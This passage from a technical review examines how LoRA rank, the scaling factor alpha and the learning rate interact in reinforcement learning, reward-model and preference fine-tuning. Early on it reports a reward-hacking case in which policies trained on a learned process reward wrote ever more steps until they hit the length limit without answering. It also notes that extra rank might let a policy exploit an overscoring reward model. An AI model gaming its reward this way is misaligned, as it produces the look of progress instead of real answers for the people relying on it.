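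Gernitis concludes that the results refute the idea that richer rewards need more capacity, but the runs were probably too short to test it. Each had 100 steps of 16 answers, or 1,600 answers. Even the distillation reward would supply only about 1.3 to 2.5 million bits, assuming one bit per token and roughly 800 to 1,500 tokens per answer. A rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers of this model has about 1.1 million parameters and could store about 2.2 million bits. The richest reward might therefore only just have filled the smallest adapter, and a run ten times as long would be a much better test.

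The process reward is the most relevant to RLHF, because it came from a learned model that had no access to the right answer. Accuracy rose at first and then fell to about zero at every rank and with full fine-tuning. Even at rank 1, the policies had learned to get more reward by writing more steps, until they reached the length limit without giving an answer. This was partly due to how the code added up the step rewards, which made some updates very large.

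### Drift from the reference model

A higher rank may let the policy move further from its starting point even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps, at ranks from 4 to 128. The KL divergence from the reference model grew with rank in all three families, and was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at the low ranks. Khan and colleagues similarly found that the policy's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, changed up to three times as much at rank 256 as at rank 8.

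Rottman and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the divergence that rises with rank. They present it as intuition for a simplified one-layer model, and it explains little of the measured effect. The bound depends on rank through the term (2√r + √d + √k)², which grows by only about 43% from rank 4 to rank 128 for a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. The proof also assumes that the LoRA matrix B starts with random numbers rather than zeros.

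The step size could explain some of the drift. All ranks used the same learning rate, and Rottman and colleagues do not report α. If the scaling factor α/r was the same for every rank, the higher ranks would have started faster and so drifted more.

Accuracy was mostly flat across ranks, except for Gemma on GSM8K without a KL penalty, where it rose with each increase in rank, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128. With the penalty, it was 48.6% at rank 4 and 46.4% at rank 128. There was only one run per setting, but a KL penalty like the one in RLHF could in principle hide the benefit of a higher rank by limiting how much the policy can change.

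In a comparison on Gemma, the reward from full fine-tuning fell to zero without the penalty, while the rank-16 reward stayed just below 4 with or without it. The low rank seems to have kept training stable, but the learning rate may also explain the difference, since a rate that suits LoRA is often too high for full fine-tuning.

### From checked answers to learned rewards

Drifting far from the reference model can make a reward model's scores wrong, but it does not have this effect on a verifiable reward. Extra rank could therefore do more harm in RLHF than in mathematics, by letting the policy reach answers that the reward model scores too highly. None of these experiments tested that directly. Even the rank-8 policy of Sun and colleagues could drift too far without a KL penalty, so using a low rank does not remove the need to monitor drift.

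Whether rank 1 is enough may depend more on whether the model already has the skill than on the type of reward. Refusing harmful requests and writing clearer summaries mostly draw on abilities a pretrained model already has, as solving school mathematics does for Qwen. Rank 1 is a reasonable first guess for such tasks, but a worse one for unfamiliar tasks such as operating a phone's interface, where it fell well behind rank 16 in the Google experiments.

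Even that gap may be due to tuning, so the decisive experiment would sweep the learning rate separately at each rank, as Thinking Machines did. Unlike theirs, it would train with a learned reward and have people or an independent judge score the answers.

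## How does the scaling factor change which rank looks best?

The scaling factor affects how fast an adapter learns at a given learning rate. Experimenters adjust it for rank in different ways, and even if every adapter has enough capacity, their choice can determine whether scores in a sweep stay flat, rise with rank or peak at a middle rank.

### Three conventions

Rank sweeps of standard LoRA either keep α fixed or raise it in proportion to the rank, often by setting α = 2r. Rank-stabilized LoRA (rsLoRA) changes the scaling factor from α/r to α/√r.

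| Convention | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α/r with α = 16 | 16 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| α/√r with α = 16 | 16 | 5.7 | 2 | 1 |
| α/r with α = 2r | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first and last rows describe the same training run at rank 8, but at rank 256 the scaling factor in the last row is 32 times the one in the first.

Under Adam, the usual optimizer, an adapter's initial learning speed is proportional to the scaling factor times r, so standard LoRA with a fixed α starts equally fast at every rank. Thinking Machines found the early learning curves for different ranks so close that they worried a bug was keeping the rank setting from taking effect. The initial speed grows in proportion to √r with rsLoRA and in proportion to r when α = 2r.

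Suppose someone tunes the learning rate at rank 8 and then sweeps rank with α = 2r. The rank-1 adapter starts learning at an eighth of the tuned speed and may not finish, while the rank-256 adapter starts at 32 times the tuned speed and may become unstable. Scores would then peak near rank 8 even if rank 1 had enough capacity for the task. Tuning at rank 64 would move the peak towards 64. This may be why the sweep in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* peaked at rank 16, the rank apparently used for tuning.

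A fixed α carries the opposite risk, that large adapters may fall behind because their updates are scaled down too much. Once the r rank-one components of BA stop pushing the output in the same direction, their sum grows only like √r, but standard LoRA still divides it by r. Quality then looks flat as rank increases, and a reader may conclude that extra rank is useless when the larger adapters only needed a higher learning rate or a longer run.

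*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) trained Llama 2 7B on mathematics, code and commonsense questions at ranks 16 and 128. It set α equal to the rank, which kept the scaling factor at 1. The scores are averages over five tests.

| Learning rate | Rank 16 | Rank 128 | Change with rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 29.37 | 33.52 | +4.15 |
| 0.0001 | 34.05 | 38.62 | +4.57 |
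| 0.00025 | 36.77 | 41.20 | +4.43 |
| 0.0005 | 39.78 | 32.60 | −7.18 |
| 0.001 | 39.19 | 17.86 | −21.33 |
| Best for each rank | 39.78 | 41.20 | +1.42 |

A sweep at a low learning rate would favor rank 128 by more than 4 points, and a sweep at a high one would favor rank 16 by 7 points or more. With the best learning rate for each rank, rank 128 scores about 1.4 points higher. Rank 128 started eight times as fast as rank 16, which helped when the learning rate was too low and hurt when it was too high.

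### Where the square root comes from

*A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (Kalajdzievski, 2023) argues that dividing by r slows learning in high-rank adapters and that the divisor should be √r. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which a larger gradient produces a larger step.

Let s be the scaling factor, x the layer's input, g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η the learning rate. B starts at zero, so A has no gradient and only B moves. The first step gives

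B = −η s g(Ax)ᵀ

For the same input, the adapter's output is then

sBAx = −η s² ‖Ax‖² g

The scaling factor s affects the change in the output twice, because it multiplies both the gradient that reaches B and the output that B produces. The squared length ‖Ax‖² is a sum of r squared numbers with the same average size, so it grows like r. The change in the output therefore grows like s²r, which stays constant across ranks only if s is proportional to 1/√r. If s is α/r, the change shrinks like 1/r, and if s is constant, it grows like r.

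The argument assumes that the entries of A start as independent random numbers with mean zero and a variance that does not depend on the rank. It also assumes that the sizes of x and g do not depend on the rank and that the number of steps is fixed. The entries of B are then of order s, so the later changes to A are of order s², or 1/r, which is too small to alter the conclusion. The theorem concerns the limit of large ranks, so it is a poor guide for choosing between ranks 1 and 4.

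Adam changes the answer because it largely ignores the size of the gradient. As an approximation, it moves every entry of B by η in the direction that lowers the loss. The first step is then

B = −η sign(g) sign(Ax)ᵀ

and the output is

sBAx = −η s ‖Ax‖₁ sign(g)

where ‖Ax‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Ax, which also grows like r. The factor now counts only once, so a constant first step requires s to be proportional to 1/r. *LoRA Training Dynamics*, a blog post, arrives at the same pair of rules, 1/r for Adam and 1/√r for gradient descent. The table shows the size of the first change in output, relative to rank 8 under the same convention.

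| Optimizer and convention | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fixed α, α/r | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.03 |
| Gradient descent, fixed α, α/√r | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent, α = 2r | 0.125 | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| Adam, fixed α, α/r | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adam, fixed α, α/√r | 0.35 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Adam, α = 2r | 0.125 | 1 | 8 | 32 |

Under Adam, rsLoRA makes larger adapters change the model faster at the start of training instead of equalizing the ranks. It may still suit the later part of a run, when the rank-one terms of BA no longer push in the same direction.

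### Does rank-stabilized scaling make high ranks better?

Kalajdzievski trained Llama 2 on 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a set of general instructions, at ranks from 4 to 2,048. Higher ranks brought little benefit with the standard scaling factor, but results improved as the rank rose with the rank-stabilized factor. The rank-2,048 adapter reached a perplexity of 1.836, compared with 1.863 for a rank-4 adapter with a tuned learning rate. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the losses were about 0.608 and 0.622.

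The experiment shows that a large adapter can benefit from its extra rank, but rank 4 did nearly as well with 1/512 as many parameters. At rank 2,048, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has as many parameters as the matrix itself.

The comparison also doesn't show that high ranks need the new factor. Kalajdzievski did not retune the learning rate for standard LoRA at high rank, and a higher one might have closed the gap. Using α/√r is the same as using standard LoRA with α multiplied by √r, which makes α about 45 times as large at rank 2,048, so the experiment compared a small α with a large one at the same learning rate.

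*Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) found the same pattern on the newer Llama-3.2-1B. With the standard scaling factor, results on OpenOrca and four language-understanding tasks were nearly identical across ranks, but under rsLoRA they improved as rank increased. The pattern is evidently repeatable, but it could come from faster learning as easily as from better use of capacity.

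The Llama 2 results in *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* favor the first explanation. At a learning rate of 0.00002, rsLoRA scored 32.83 at rank 16 and 37.35 at rank 128, about 3.5 and 3.8 points above standard LoRA. But with a suitable learning rate, standard LoRA reached 39.78 and 41.20 at the same ranks. Nobody tuned rsLoRA in the same way, so it might have improved too. Lee and colleagues found that the advantages of nine LoRA variants mostly disappeared after tuning, but rsLoRA was not one of the nine.

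### A square-root law with a much larger α

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* argues that most people set α far too low. Its main experiments used supervised training on Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. For each rank, it fixed the learning rate at a value suited to full fine-tuning (0.00001 or 0.00002) and looked for the α with the lowest loss on held-out data. The best α followed

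α ≈ C√r

with C at 256 for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one on Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset. On OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning traces, C was 1,024 for both.

With C = 256, the recommended α is 256 at rank 1, 724 at rank 8, 2,048 at rank 64 and 4,096 at rank 256, which gives scaling factors α/r of 256, 91, 32 and 16. This is the same as using the rsLoRA rule with α set to 256, whereas many experimenters would use 16 or 32.

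The evidence for a large α at these learning rates is stronger than the evidence for an exact square root. The fitted equation sets the exponent of r at one half and estimates only C, so the fit did not test other exponents. C also varied fourfold between settings. The law holds for a learning rate that is low for LoRA, which needed a rate about ten times higher when α was 16, and a large α partly makes up for the low rate.

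The theoretical case compares the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends, for an adapter and for the full weights. If the entries of A start with standard deviation σ, the adapter's total curvature at the start is α²σ²/r times that of the full weights. The two match when α = √r/σ, which is about 111√r for a layer with 4,096 inputs and the usual starting values, less than half of the fitted 256√r. The study suggests that total curvature is a rough guide to the largest curvature, which limits stability.

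Apart from σ, α²/r equals the s²r in Kalajdzievski's derivation. Both arguments for the square root therefore depend on how gradient descent behaves, although the experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam.

Still, the law made the comparison between ranks much less sensitive to tuning. The study repeated the Llama 2 experiment with α proportional to √r, scaling α by five factors from 1 to 10 and keeping the learning rate at 0.00002. Rank 128 beat rank 16 each time, by 2.0 to 3.9 points. Some of the contrast arises because the earlier sweep of learning rates, with α = r, covered a fiftyfold range instead of a tenfold one. But even within a tenfold part of that sweep, the result went from a 4.6-point lead for rank 128 at a learning rate of 0.0001 to a 21-point lead for rank 16 at 0.001.

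### Is raising α the same as raising the learning rate?

On one view, α and the learning rate both set the size of the weight updates, so an experimenter can fix α and tune only the learning rate. Thinking Machines could not improve on a fixed α of 32, which fits this view.

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* disagrees. Its best evidence comes from a joint search that found the learning rate with the lowest loss for each α. That loss kept falling as α rose, and fell more at high ranks. If α and the learning rate were interchangeable, the lowest loss would have been the same at every α.

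The differences on benchmarks were modest. With Llama 2, the best α at a fixed learning rate beat the best learning rate at a fixed α by 0.8 points at rank 16 (40.55 against 39.78) and 1.3 points at rank 128 (42.53 against 41.20). The spread between repeated runs in the same study suggests a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points for such a gap. The gaps are therefore about two standard errors at rank 16 and three at rank 128, before correcting for each score being the best of several single runs. The study reports gaps of 1.3 and 2.2 points, but those figures use the best setting for each test separately.

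A longer experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 350,000 reasoning traces. Going from rank 64 to rank 256 raised the average score by 1.3 points (from 39.55 to 40.89) with a tenfold higher learning rate, and by 3.4 points (from 39.41 to 42.84) with the large α. The study tried only one higher learning rate, so a smaller increase might have done better at rank 256.

Thinking Machines worked out exactly which settings are equivalent under Adam. Divide α by pq, multiply both A's initial size and A's learning rate by p, and multiply B's learning rate by q. Training then proceeds as before, for any positive p and q. (Adam's ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, has to be zero or rescaled to match.)

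Setting p = 1 and q = 10 shows that raising α tenfold is the same as raising only B's learning rate tenfold. Most training code uses one learning rate for both matrices, so raising that rate also makes A move faster. The two views therefore differ on whether A's movement matters.

When A has barely moved from its starting values, α and the learning rate are nearly interchangeable. When A has moved a long way, they are not. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, give a formula that shows the transition. For a layer of width n, the change in output at each step is of the order of the larger of

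ηsr and η²srn

The first term comes from changes in B, and the second from changes in both matrices. Raising s tenfold raises both terms tenfold, while raising η tenfold raises the second a hundredfold. This simplified formula assumes one training example, one trainable adapter, and updates that use only the sign of each gradient in place of Adam.

A rough estimate of when changes to A start to matter is the number of steps its entries take to move by their initial size. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, that typical size is usually about 0.009. If Adam moves an entry steadily in one direction, it takes about 9,000 steps to move that far at a learning rate of 0.000001, 450 steps at 0.00002 and 45 at 0.0002. Entries whose gradients keep changing sign move more slowly. But changes to A that line up with the input can affect the output well before its entries have moved that far.

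The Llama 2 searches at rank 16 fit this account. They started from the same learning rate and an α of 16. The best learning rate was 25 times its starting value, while the best α was about 140 times its starting value. α would have needed to rise about 25-fold if the two were fully interchangeable, and 625-fold if only the second term in the formula mattered. The observed increase lies between these, although the searches were too coarse to give a precise figure.

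The study explains the advantage of a large α differently. It divides each step's change in the weights into a signal, s(BΔA + ΔB·A), and a drift, sΔBΔA, where ΔA and ΔB are that step's changes to A and B. The signal points in a direction that lowers the loss, but the drift may not. Under Adam, raising α increases both by the same factor, while raising the learning rate increases the drift faster than the signal. In a small test network, training diverged at 128 times the original learning rate but stayed stable at 256 times the original α.

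This explanation leaves out the accumulated movement of A over many steps, which could matter more than the drift within any one step. B starts at zero, so its later size also depends on the learning rate, and BΔA grows like η², just as the drift does. Comparing a higher α with a higher learning rate for B alone would not distinguish between the two explanations, because those runs should be identical. Varying the learning rate for A alone would at least show how much A's movement helps or hurts.

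The theory also doesn't explain the square root. When s = α/r, the rank cancels from both terms in the formula of Chen and colleagues, so at a fixed learning rate the best α should be the same for every rank. But the formula covers a fixed number of steps, and the best α may rise with rank only because the pieces of a large adapter stop working in the same direction later in training.

### Preference and safety training

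No published study seems to have directly tested rank-stabilized scaling in DPO, RLHF or safety training, so its effect there is inferred from supervised training.

The closest test used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not DPO or RLHF. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* reports average scores of 42.3 for rsLoRA and 42.5 for standard LoRA, both at rank 32 with α = 64. rsLoRA divides α by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself, which raised the scaling factor from 2 to 11.3 with no apparent effect on the average. But the scores in the rsLoRA row are all identical to those in a row from a separate test of learning rates, so one of the rows may be a copying error. Even if both rows are correct, the comparison covers only one rank, so it cannot show whether rsLoRA changes which rank looks best.

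*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* also tested its large α in reinforcement learning on mathematics, at rank 64 and a learning rate of 0.000001. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 53.9 before training, 53.5 with ordinary LoRA, 53.1 with ten times the learning rate and 54.7 with the large α. The paper reports a much larger gain on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 29.1 with ordinary LoRA to 41.3 with the large α. Those figures are doubtful because it reports a MATH-500 score of 31.25% for the untrained model, while *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* measured 72.0% for the same model.

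*Activation Boundary Matching* (2025), which proposes a new way to initialize adapters, compared several LoRA methods after supervised instruction training using AlpacaEval, a preference-style score. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, rsLoRA had the highest raw win rate but lost its lead after correction for answer length, so some of its advantage may have come from longer answers.

The scaling factor could matter a good deal in preference training because the learning rates are often low. Yunis and colleagues, for example, trained their DPO models for 512 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. An entry of A that moved steadily in one direction would have changed by about 0.005, roughly half its typical starting size in a layer with 4,096 inputs. In runs like this, α and the learning rate should be closer to interchangeable, and a larger α could speed up an adapter that is learning too slowly. The α of 1 that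 lowered Sun and colleagues' PPO result by about 6 points was equivalent to cutting B's learning rate to a sixty-fourth of its value.

In RLHF with rsLoRA and a fixed α, a rank-64 policy would initially change 2.8 times as fast as a rank-8 one. If the rank-64 policy then earned a higher reward, the cause could be its speed rather than its capacity, and it might also have drifted further from the reference model.

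## How should the learning rate change with rank?

How the learning rate should change with rank depends on LoRA's scaling factor, α/r. In standard LoRA with a fixed α, the factor shrinks as the rank grows, and the best learning rate is nearly the same at every rank. If α rises in proportion to the rank, the best rate roughly halves each time the rank quadruples. The evidence for these rules comes from supervised training and from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When Sidahmed and colleagues tuned reward models separately at each rank, the best rates varied up to tenfold and did not closely follow either rule. Comparing the ranks at a single learning rate could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about the effect of rank.

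### What one fixed rate does to a comparison

When a sweep over ranks uses a single learning rate, each rank trains at a different distance from its own best rate. How much this lowers the scores depends on how quickly they fall on either side of the best rate. Lee and colleagues measured this by training Gemma-3-1B on 100,000 mathematics examples at rank 128. They compared plain LoRA with variants such as PiSSA, which starts A and B from the strongest directions of the original weight matrix. The scores are average accuracies over three runs, in percent, with a batch size of 64.

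| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000063 | 0.0002 | 0.00063 | 0.002 | 0.0063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 9.1 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| PiSSA | 13.7 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 9.6 | 0.3 |

For plain LoRA, a learning rate about a third of the best one lowers the score by 3 points, and a rate about three times the best one lowers it by 7. At ten times the best rate, the model gets nothing right. Using the same rate for every rank therefore lowers quality most at the rank with the lowest best rate.

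The learning rate also changes how PiSSA compares with plain LoRA. PiSSA leads by 3 points at 0.0002 and trails by more than a point at 0.00063, but their best scores differ by only 0.2 points. The original PiSSA paper reported a gain of around 10% over plain LoRA on GSM8K, and the paper on DoRA, another variant, reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions. With tuned rates on Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of plain LoRA and nine variants were within 0.84 points of each other. If two ranks have different best rates, comparing them at a single rate could also make one look misleadingly better.

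Lee and colleagues attribute the differences in best learning rate to the curvature of the loss at the start of training. In the classical theory, which assumes a quadratic loss and plain gradient descent, training diverges at rates above 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. On Qwen3-0.6B, λ was about ten times as large for PiSSA as for plain LoRA, and PiSSA's best rate was about a tenth as high. For LoRA-GA, a variant that starts from the directions of the loss gradient, λ was up to 100 times as large as for plain LoRA, but the best rate was only 18 times lower. The runs used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so the classical theory is only a rough guide.

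On some tasks the learning rate matters much less. At rank 8 on Qwen3-0.6B, plain LoRA stayed within a point of its best mathematics score (49.0%) at every rate tested from 0.00011 to 0.002, an 18-fold range.

Tuning the learning rate does not always make different ranks perform equally well. On Gemma-3-1B, Lee and colleagues tuned the rate at each rank from 4 to 256, and scores on mathematics and code still rose with rank. Comparing ranks at their tuned learning rates can therefore show when adapter capacity matters.

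The best learning rate also depends on the batch size. For plain LoRA on Gemma-3-1B, it rose from 0.0002 with batches of 16 to 0.0011 with batches of 128, while the best score barely changed. A rate taken from a study that used a different batch size may therefore be wrong for every rank in a sweep.

### The argument for Adam

Under Adam, each entry of B at first moves by about the learning rate η at every step, and all r pieces of BA push the output the same way. With a scaling factor s, the change in the output therefore grows like

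s × η × r

To keep this change the same at every rank, η must be proportional to 1/(sr). If s = α/r, the rank cancels and one learning rate suits all ranks. If s is constant, the learning rate must be proportional to 1/r, so rank 64 needs an eighth of the rate that suits rank 8.

Thinking Machines explain the first case by treating (1/r)BA as an average of r pieces. The expected first update to each piece does not depend on the number of pieces, so the expected first update to their average is the same at every rank. Individual runs can still differ because each piece's contribution depends on its random row of A. If the entries of A are drawn from a normal distribution at initialization, the size of a piece's contribution for a given input has a standard deviation of about 75% of its mean. Averaging over 64 pieces reduces this to about 9%, while a rank-1 adapter has only one piece in each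 matrix and so gets no such reduction there. Averaging across the model's many adapted matrices should remove much of the difference.

Under plain gradient descent, the first change grows like s²ηr instead, so the best rate is proportional to 1/(s²r). In standard LoRA with a fixed α, the best rate would rise in proportion to the rank, so rank 64 would need 64 times the rate of rank 1. Experimenters usually train language models with Adam or AdamW, so the Adam rule is more useful for preference training.

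### What changes when A moves

The argument so far covers only the start of training, when B is small and changes to A have almost no effect. Chen and colleagues extend it to a fixed number of steps in which both matrices change. As the rank r and the layer's width n grow, the larger of their two terms for the change in output is η²srn. To keep this term constant, η must be proportional to 1/√(srn), so it depends less strongly on rank than at the first step.

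They derive rules for the usual starting values and for the reverse, where B starts random and A starts at zero. The first-step column below keeps only the term for the matrix that changes first. Each entry shows how the best learning rate scales, ignoring constants.

| Starting values | Scaling factor | From the first step alone | When both matrices move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random A, zero B | Constant | r^(−1) | n^(−1/2) r^(−1/2) |
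| Random A, zero B | 1/√r | r^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) r^(−1/4) |
| Random A, zero B | 1/r | No dependence on r | n^(−1/2) |
| Random B, zero A | Constant | n^(−1) | n^(−1) |
| Random B, zero A | 1/r | r n^(−1) | The smaller of r n^(−1) and n^(−1/2) |
| Full fine-tuning | None | n^(−1) | n^(−1) |

With a constant scaling factor and the usual starting values, going from rank 4 to rank 1,024 would require cutting the learning rate 256-fold under the first-step rule, but only 16-fold once A is moving.

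Changes to A can start to matter early in a run. The entries of Ax start at a typical size of about 1. Once B is no longer zero, each step can shift them by up to about ηn, the learning rate times the number of inputs to the layer. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and 4,096 inputs, that is about 0.08 per step, so about 12 steps in a consistent direction would change the entries by as much as their starting size. This should take longer in ordinary training, because different examples pull A in different directions.

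With the reversed starting values, the best learning rate does not depend on rank if the scaling factor is constant. Chen and colleagues give the random entries of B a variance of 1/r, so higher-rank adapters start with smaller entries. The first change to A then has about the same effect on the output at every rank. If the scaling factor is 1/r instead, the best learning rate rises in proportion to rank until the rank reaches √n (64 for a layer of width 4,096), then stays constant.

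### Do the rules hold in practice?

Chen and colleagues tested the rules in supervised training on five language and vision models. With the usual starting values, they tried ranks 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, doubling the learning rate from one run to the next. When the scaling factor was constant, the best rate fell as the rank rose. In most models it halved each time the rank quadrupled, as the exponent of −1/2 predicts. When the factor was 1/r, the best rates for all ranks were typically within a factor of two of each other.

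*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* provides a separate check. In its constant-factor results for Llama 2, the best learning rate fell by half, from 0.0005 at rank 16 to 0.00025 at rank 128. The exponent of −1/2 predicts a drop by a factor of 2.8, and the first-step rule predicts a drop by a factor of eight, to about 0.00006. The first-step rule lowers the rate too much, since rank 128 scored at least 2.6 points below its best at rates of 0.0001 and below. The tested rates were too far apart to measure the exponent more precisely.

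Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by a factor of less than two between rank 4 and rank 512, using a scaling factor of α/r with α fixed at 32. If the scaling factor were constant instead, a best learning rate proportional to r^(−1/2) would change 11-fold over that range. The best rate was somewhat lower at rank 1. Chen and colleagues also found slightly lower best rates at rank 4 than at higher ranks.

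A possible reason is that two other parts of the update matter more at low rank. The main part comes from changes to B, another comes from changes to A, and the third comes from the product of the two changes. Relative to the main part, the other two shrink like 1/√r. All three are similar in size at rank 1, but at rank 256 each extra part is about a sixteenth as large as the main one. If they have equal constants and always add up, the best rate at rank 1 would be about 0.6 times its value at very high rank. It would rise by a factor of about 1.4 between ranks 4 and 512, which is consistent with what Thinking Machines measured.

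For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 GSM8K problems at ranks 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. They used GRPO with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. With a scaling factor of 1/r, the best learning rate was nearly the same at all five ranks, but with a constant factor it fell as the rank rose. The best rewards were similar across ranks, which again suggests that rank 1 is enough for this kind of task. However, the test set had only 50 problems, so the choice of problems alone could give each score a standard error of up to 7 points, and the test could have missed a modest advantage for a higher rank.

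Chen and colleagues' runs were very sensitive to learning rates above the best one. For full fine-tuning and for a rank-256 adapter with random B, they compared the best rate, about 0.0000038, with one four times higher. At the higher rate, the reward collapsed to nearly zero and the models kept writing until they reached the length limit. In a sweep with only the higher rate, the collapse might have looked like a problem with the adapter. By contrast, Thinking Machines found in its reinforcement-learning runs that LoRA worked well over a wider range of rates than full fine-tuning did.

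### The tenfold rule for full fine-tuning

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning requires a larger learning rate adjustment than comparing ranks does. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. They fitted a formula to sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu 3 and estimated the ratio at 9.8. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a replication on Qwen3-4B, also found a ratio of about ten. In supervised training, it found that the best rate was lower at lower ranks.

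Thinking Machines do not have a theory that explains the observed ratio. Their attempt to derive it predicts the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and α = 32. The observed ratio may be lower because changes to A have more effect as B grows, so a rate that suited the first steps would be too high later on. Thinking Machines also found preliminary evidence that the best ratio is nearer 15 in runs of under about 100 steps, which supports this explanation.

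Chen and colleagues' rules predict that, with the usual starting values and a factor of 1/r, the best LoRA learning rate scales like n^(−1/2) with width n, while the best full fine-tuning rate scales like n^(−1). Their ratio should therefore grow like √n, doubling between widths of 2,048 and 8,192. Thinking Machines found no change in the ratio with width, but their fit may have missed a twofold difference because the loss changes slowly near the best rate. Chen and colleagues' experiments do not settle the question either, because they varied the rank within each model and did not isolate the effect of width.

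The tenfold rule also assumes an α of about 32. By the same rules, quadrupling α to 128 should lower the best LoRA rate by a factor of two to four, depending on how much A changes during training. When B was initialized randomly and the scaling factor was constant, the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning were close in most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested. With that setup, the rate could be tuned on an adapter, which takes less compute, and then used for full fine-tuning.

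### Reward models tuned at each rank

Sidahmed and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at each rank on two of their reward-model datasets. They tried four rates from 0.00002 to 0.0002 for the adapters, each with several levels of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). That made 24 combinations per rank on the helpfulness data and 16 on the interface data. The best rates for PaLM 2 S were:

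| Data | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Actions in a phone interface | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |

Of the four ranks, the best learning rate was lowest at rank 16 on both datasets. It was a fifth of the best rate at rank 1 on the helpfulness data and a quarter on the interface data, close to the quarter that the exponent of −1/2 predicts with a constant scaling factor. But the same rule predicts that the best rate at rank 8 should be about a third of the rate at rank 1, and the two were equal on both datasets. Sidahmed and colleagues do not state the scaling factor or the optimizer, so it is unclear which rule should apply.

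Several of the best learning rates were at the edge of the range tested. On the helpfulness data, rank 16 did best at the lowest rate and rank 4 at the highest. On the interface data, ranks 1 and 8 did best at the highest rate. The true best rates could therefore be further apart than the table shows. They could also be closer together. If accuracy is nearly the same at all four rates, noise or the level of dropout can determine which one scores best.

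However, the low learning rate for rank 16 on the helpfulness data does not look like chance, because the two smaller PaLM 2 models also did best at 0.00002 with rank-16 adapters. Sidahmed and colleagues list no other ranks for those models on this dataset, so the low rate could be due to the data rather than the rank.

Suppose they had instead run every rank at 0.0002, the best LoRA learning rate they found for harmlessness reward models. The table shows the ratio of this rate to each rank's own best rate, and the same ratio for a sweep at 0.00002.

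| Data and fixed rate | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers, 0.0002 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Phone interface, 0.0002 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Helpful answers, 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Phone interface, 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At a learning rate of 0.0002, rank 16 would have been the furthest from its best learning rate on both datasets. The results might have suggested that quality peaks at rank 4 or 8 and that higher ranks overfit. At 0.00002, rank 16 would have been the closest to its best learning rate, and reward models might have seemed to need a high rank.

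A small change in accuracy would have been enough to produce either result, because with tuned settings the four ranks differed by only 1.3 points on the helpfulness data and 1.4 points on the interface data. If the other ranks had kept their scores, losing 2 points would have moved rank 16 from first to last on the interface data. Sidahmed and colleagues report accuracy only at the best settings, so the loss at a learning rate of 0.0002 is unknown. It could have been small if these reward models tolerate a wide range of learning rates, as Qwen3-0.6B did at rank 8.

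The same experiments give mixed support for the tenfold rule. The best LoRA rate was 20 times the full fine-tuning rate for harmlessness and ten times for Reddit summaries. On the interface data, the ratio was between 5 and 20, depending on the rank. On the helpfulness data, it was between 0.2 and 2, and for the smallest model it was 0.1. The rule is a reasonable starting point for a search, but following it on the helpfulness data would have made the LoRA rate far too high.

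Sidahmed and colleagues list at most one policy learning rate per dataset. It was 0.00001 for Reddit summaries and 0.0001 for text messages, although both used the same reward model. The rate was 0.00000001 for answering questions about images with Gemini Pro. On that task, full fine-tuning improved accuracy by 5.5 points over the supervised model, while adapters of rank 1 to 32 improved it by 2.5 to 3.9 points. If full fine-tuning and LoRA shared that rate, the adapters probably learned too slowly, and the gap is weak evidence about the rank they needed.

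### DPO and the earlier sweeps

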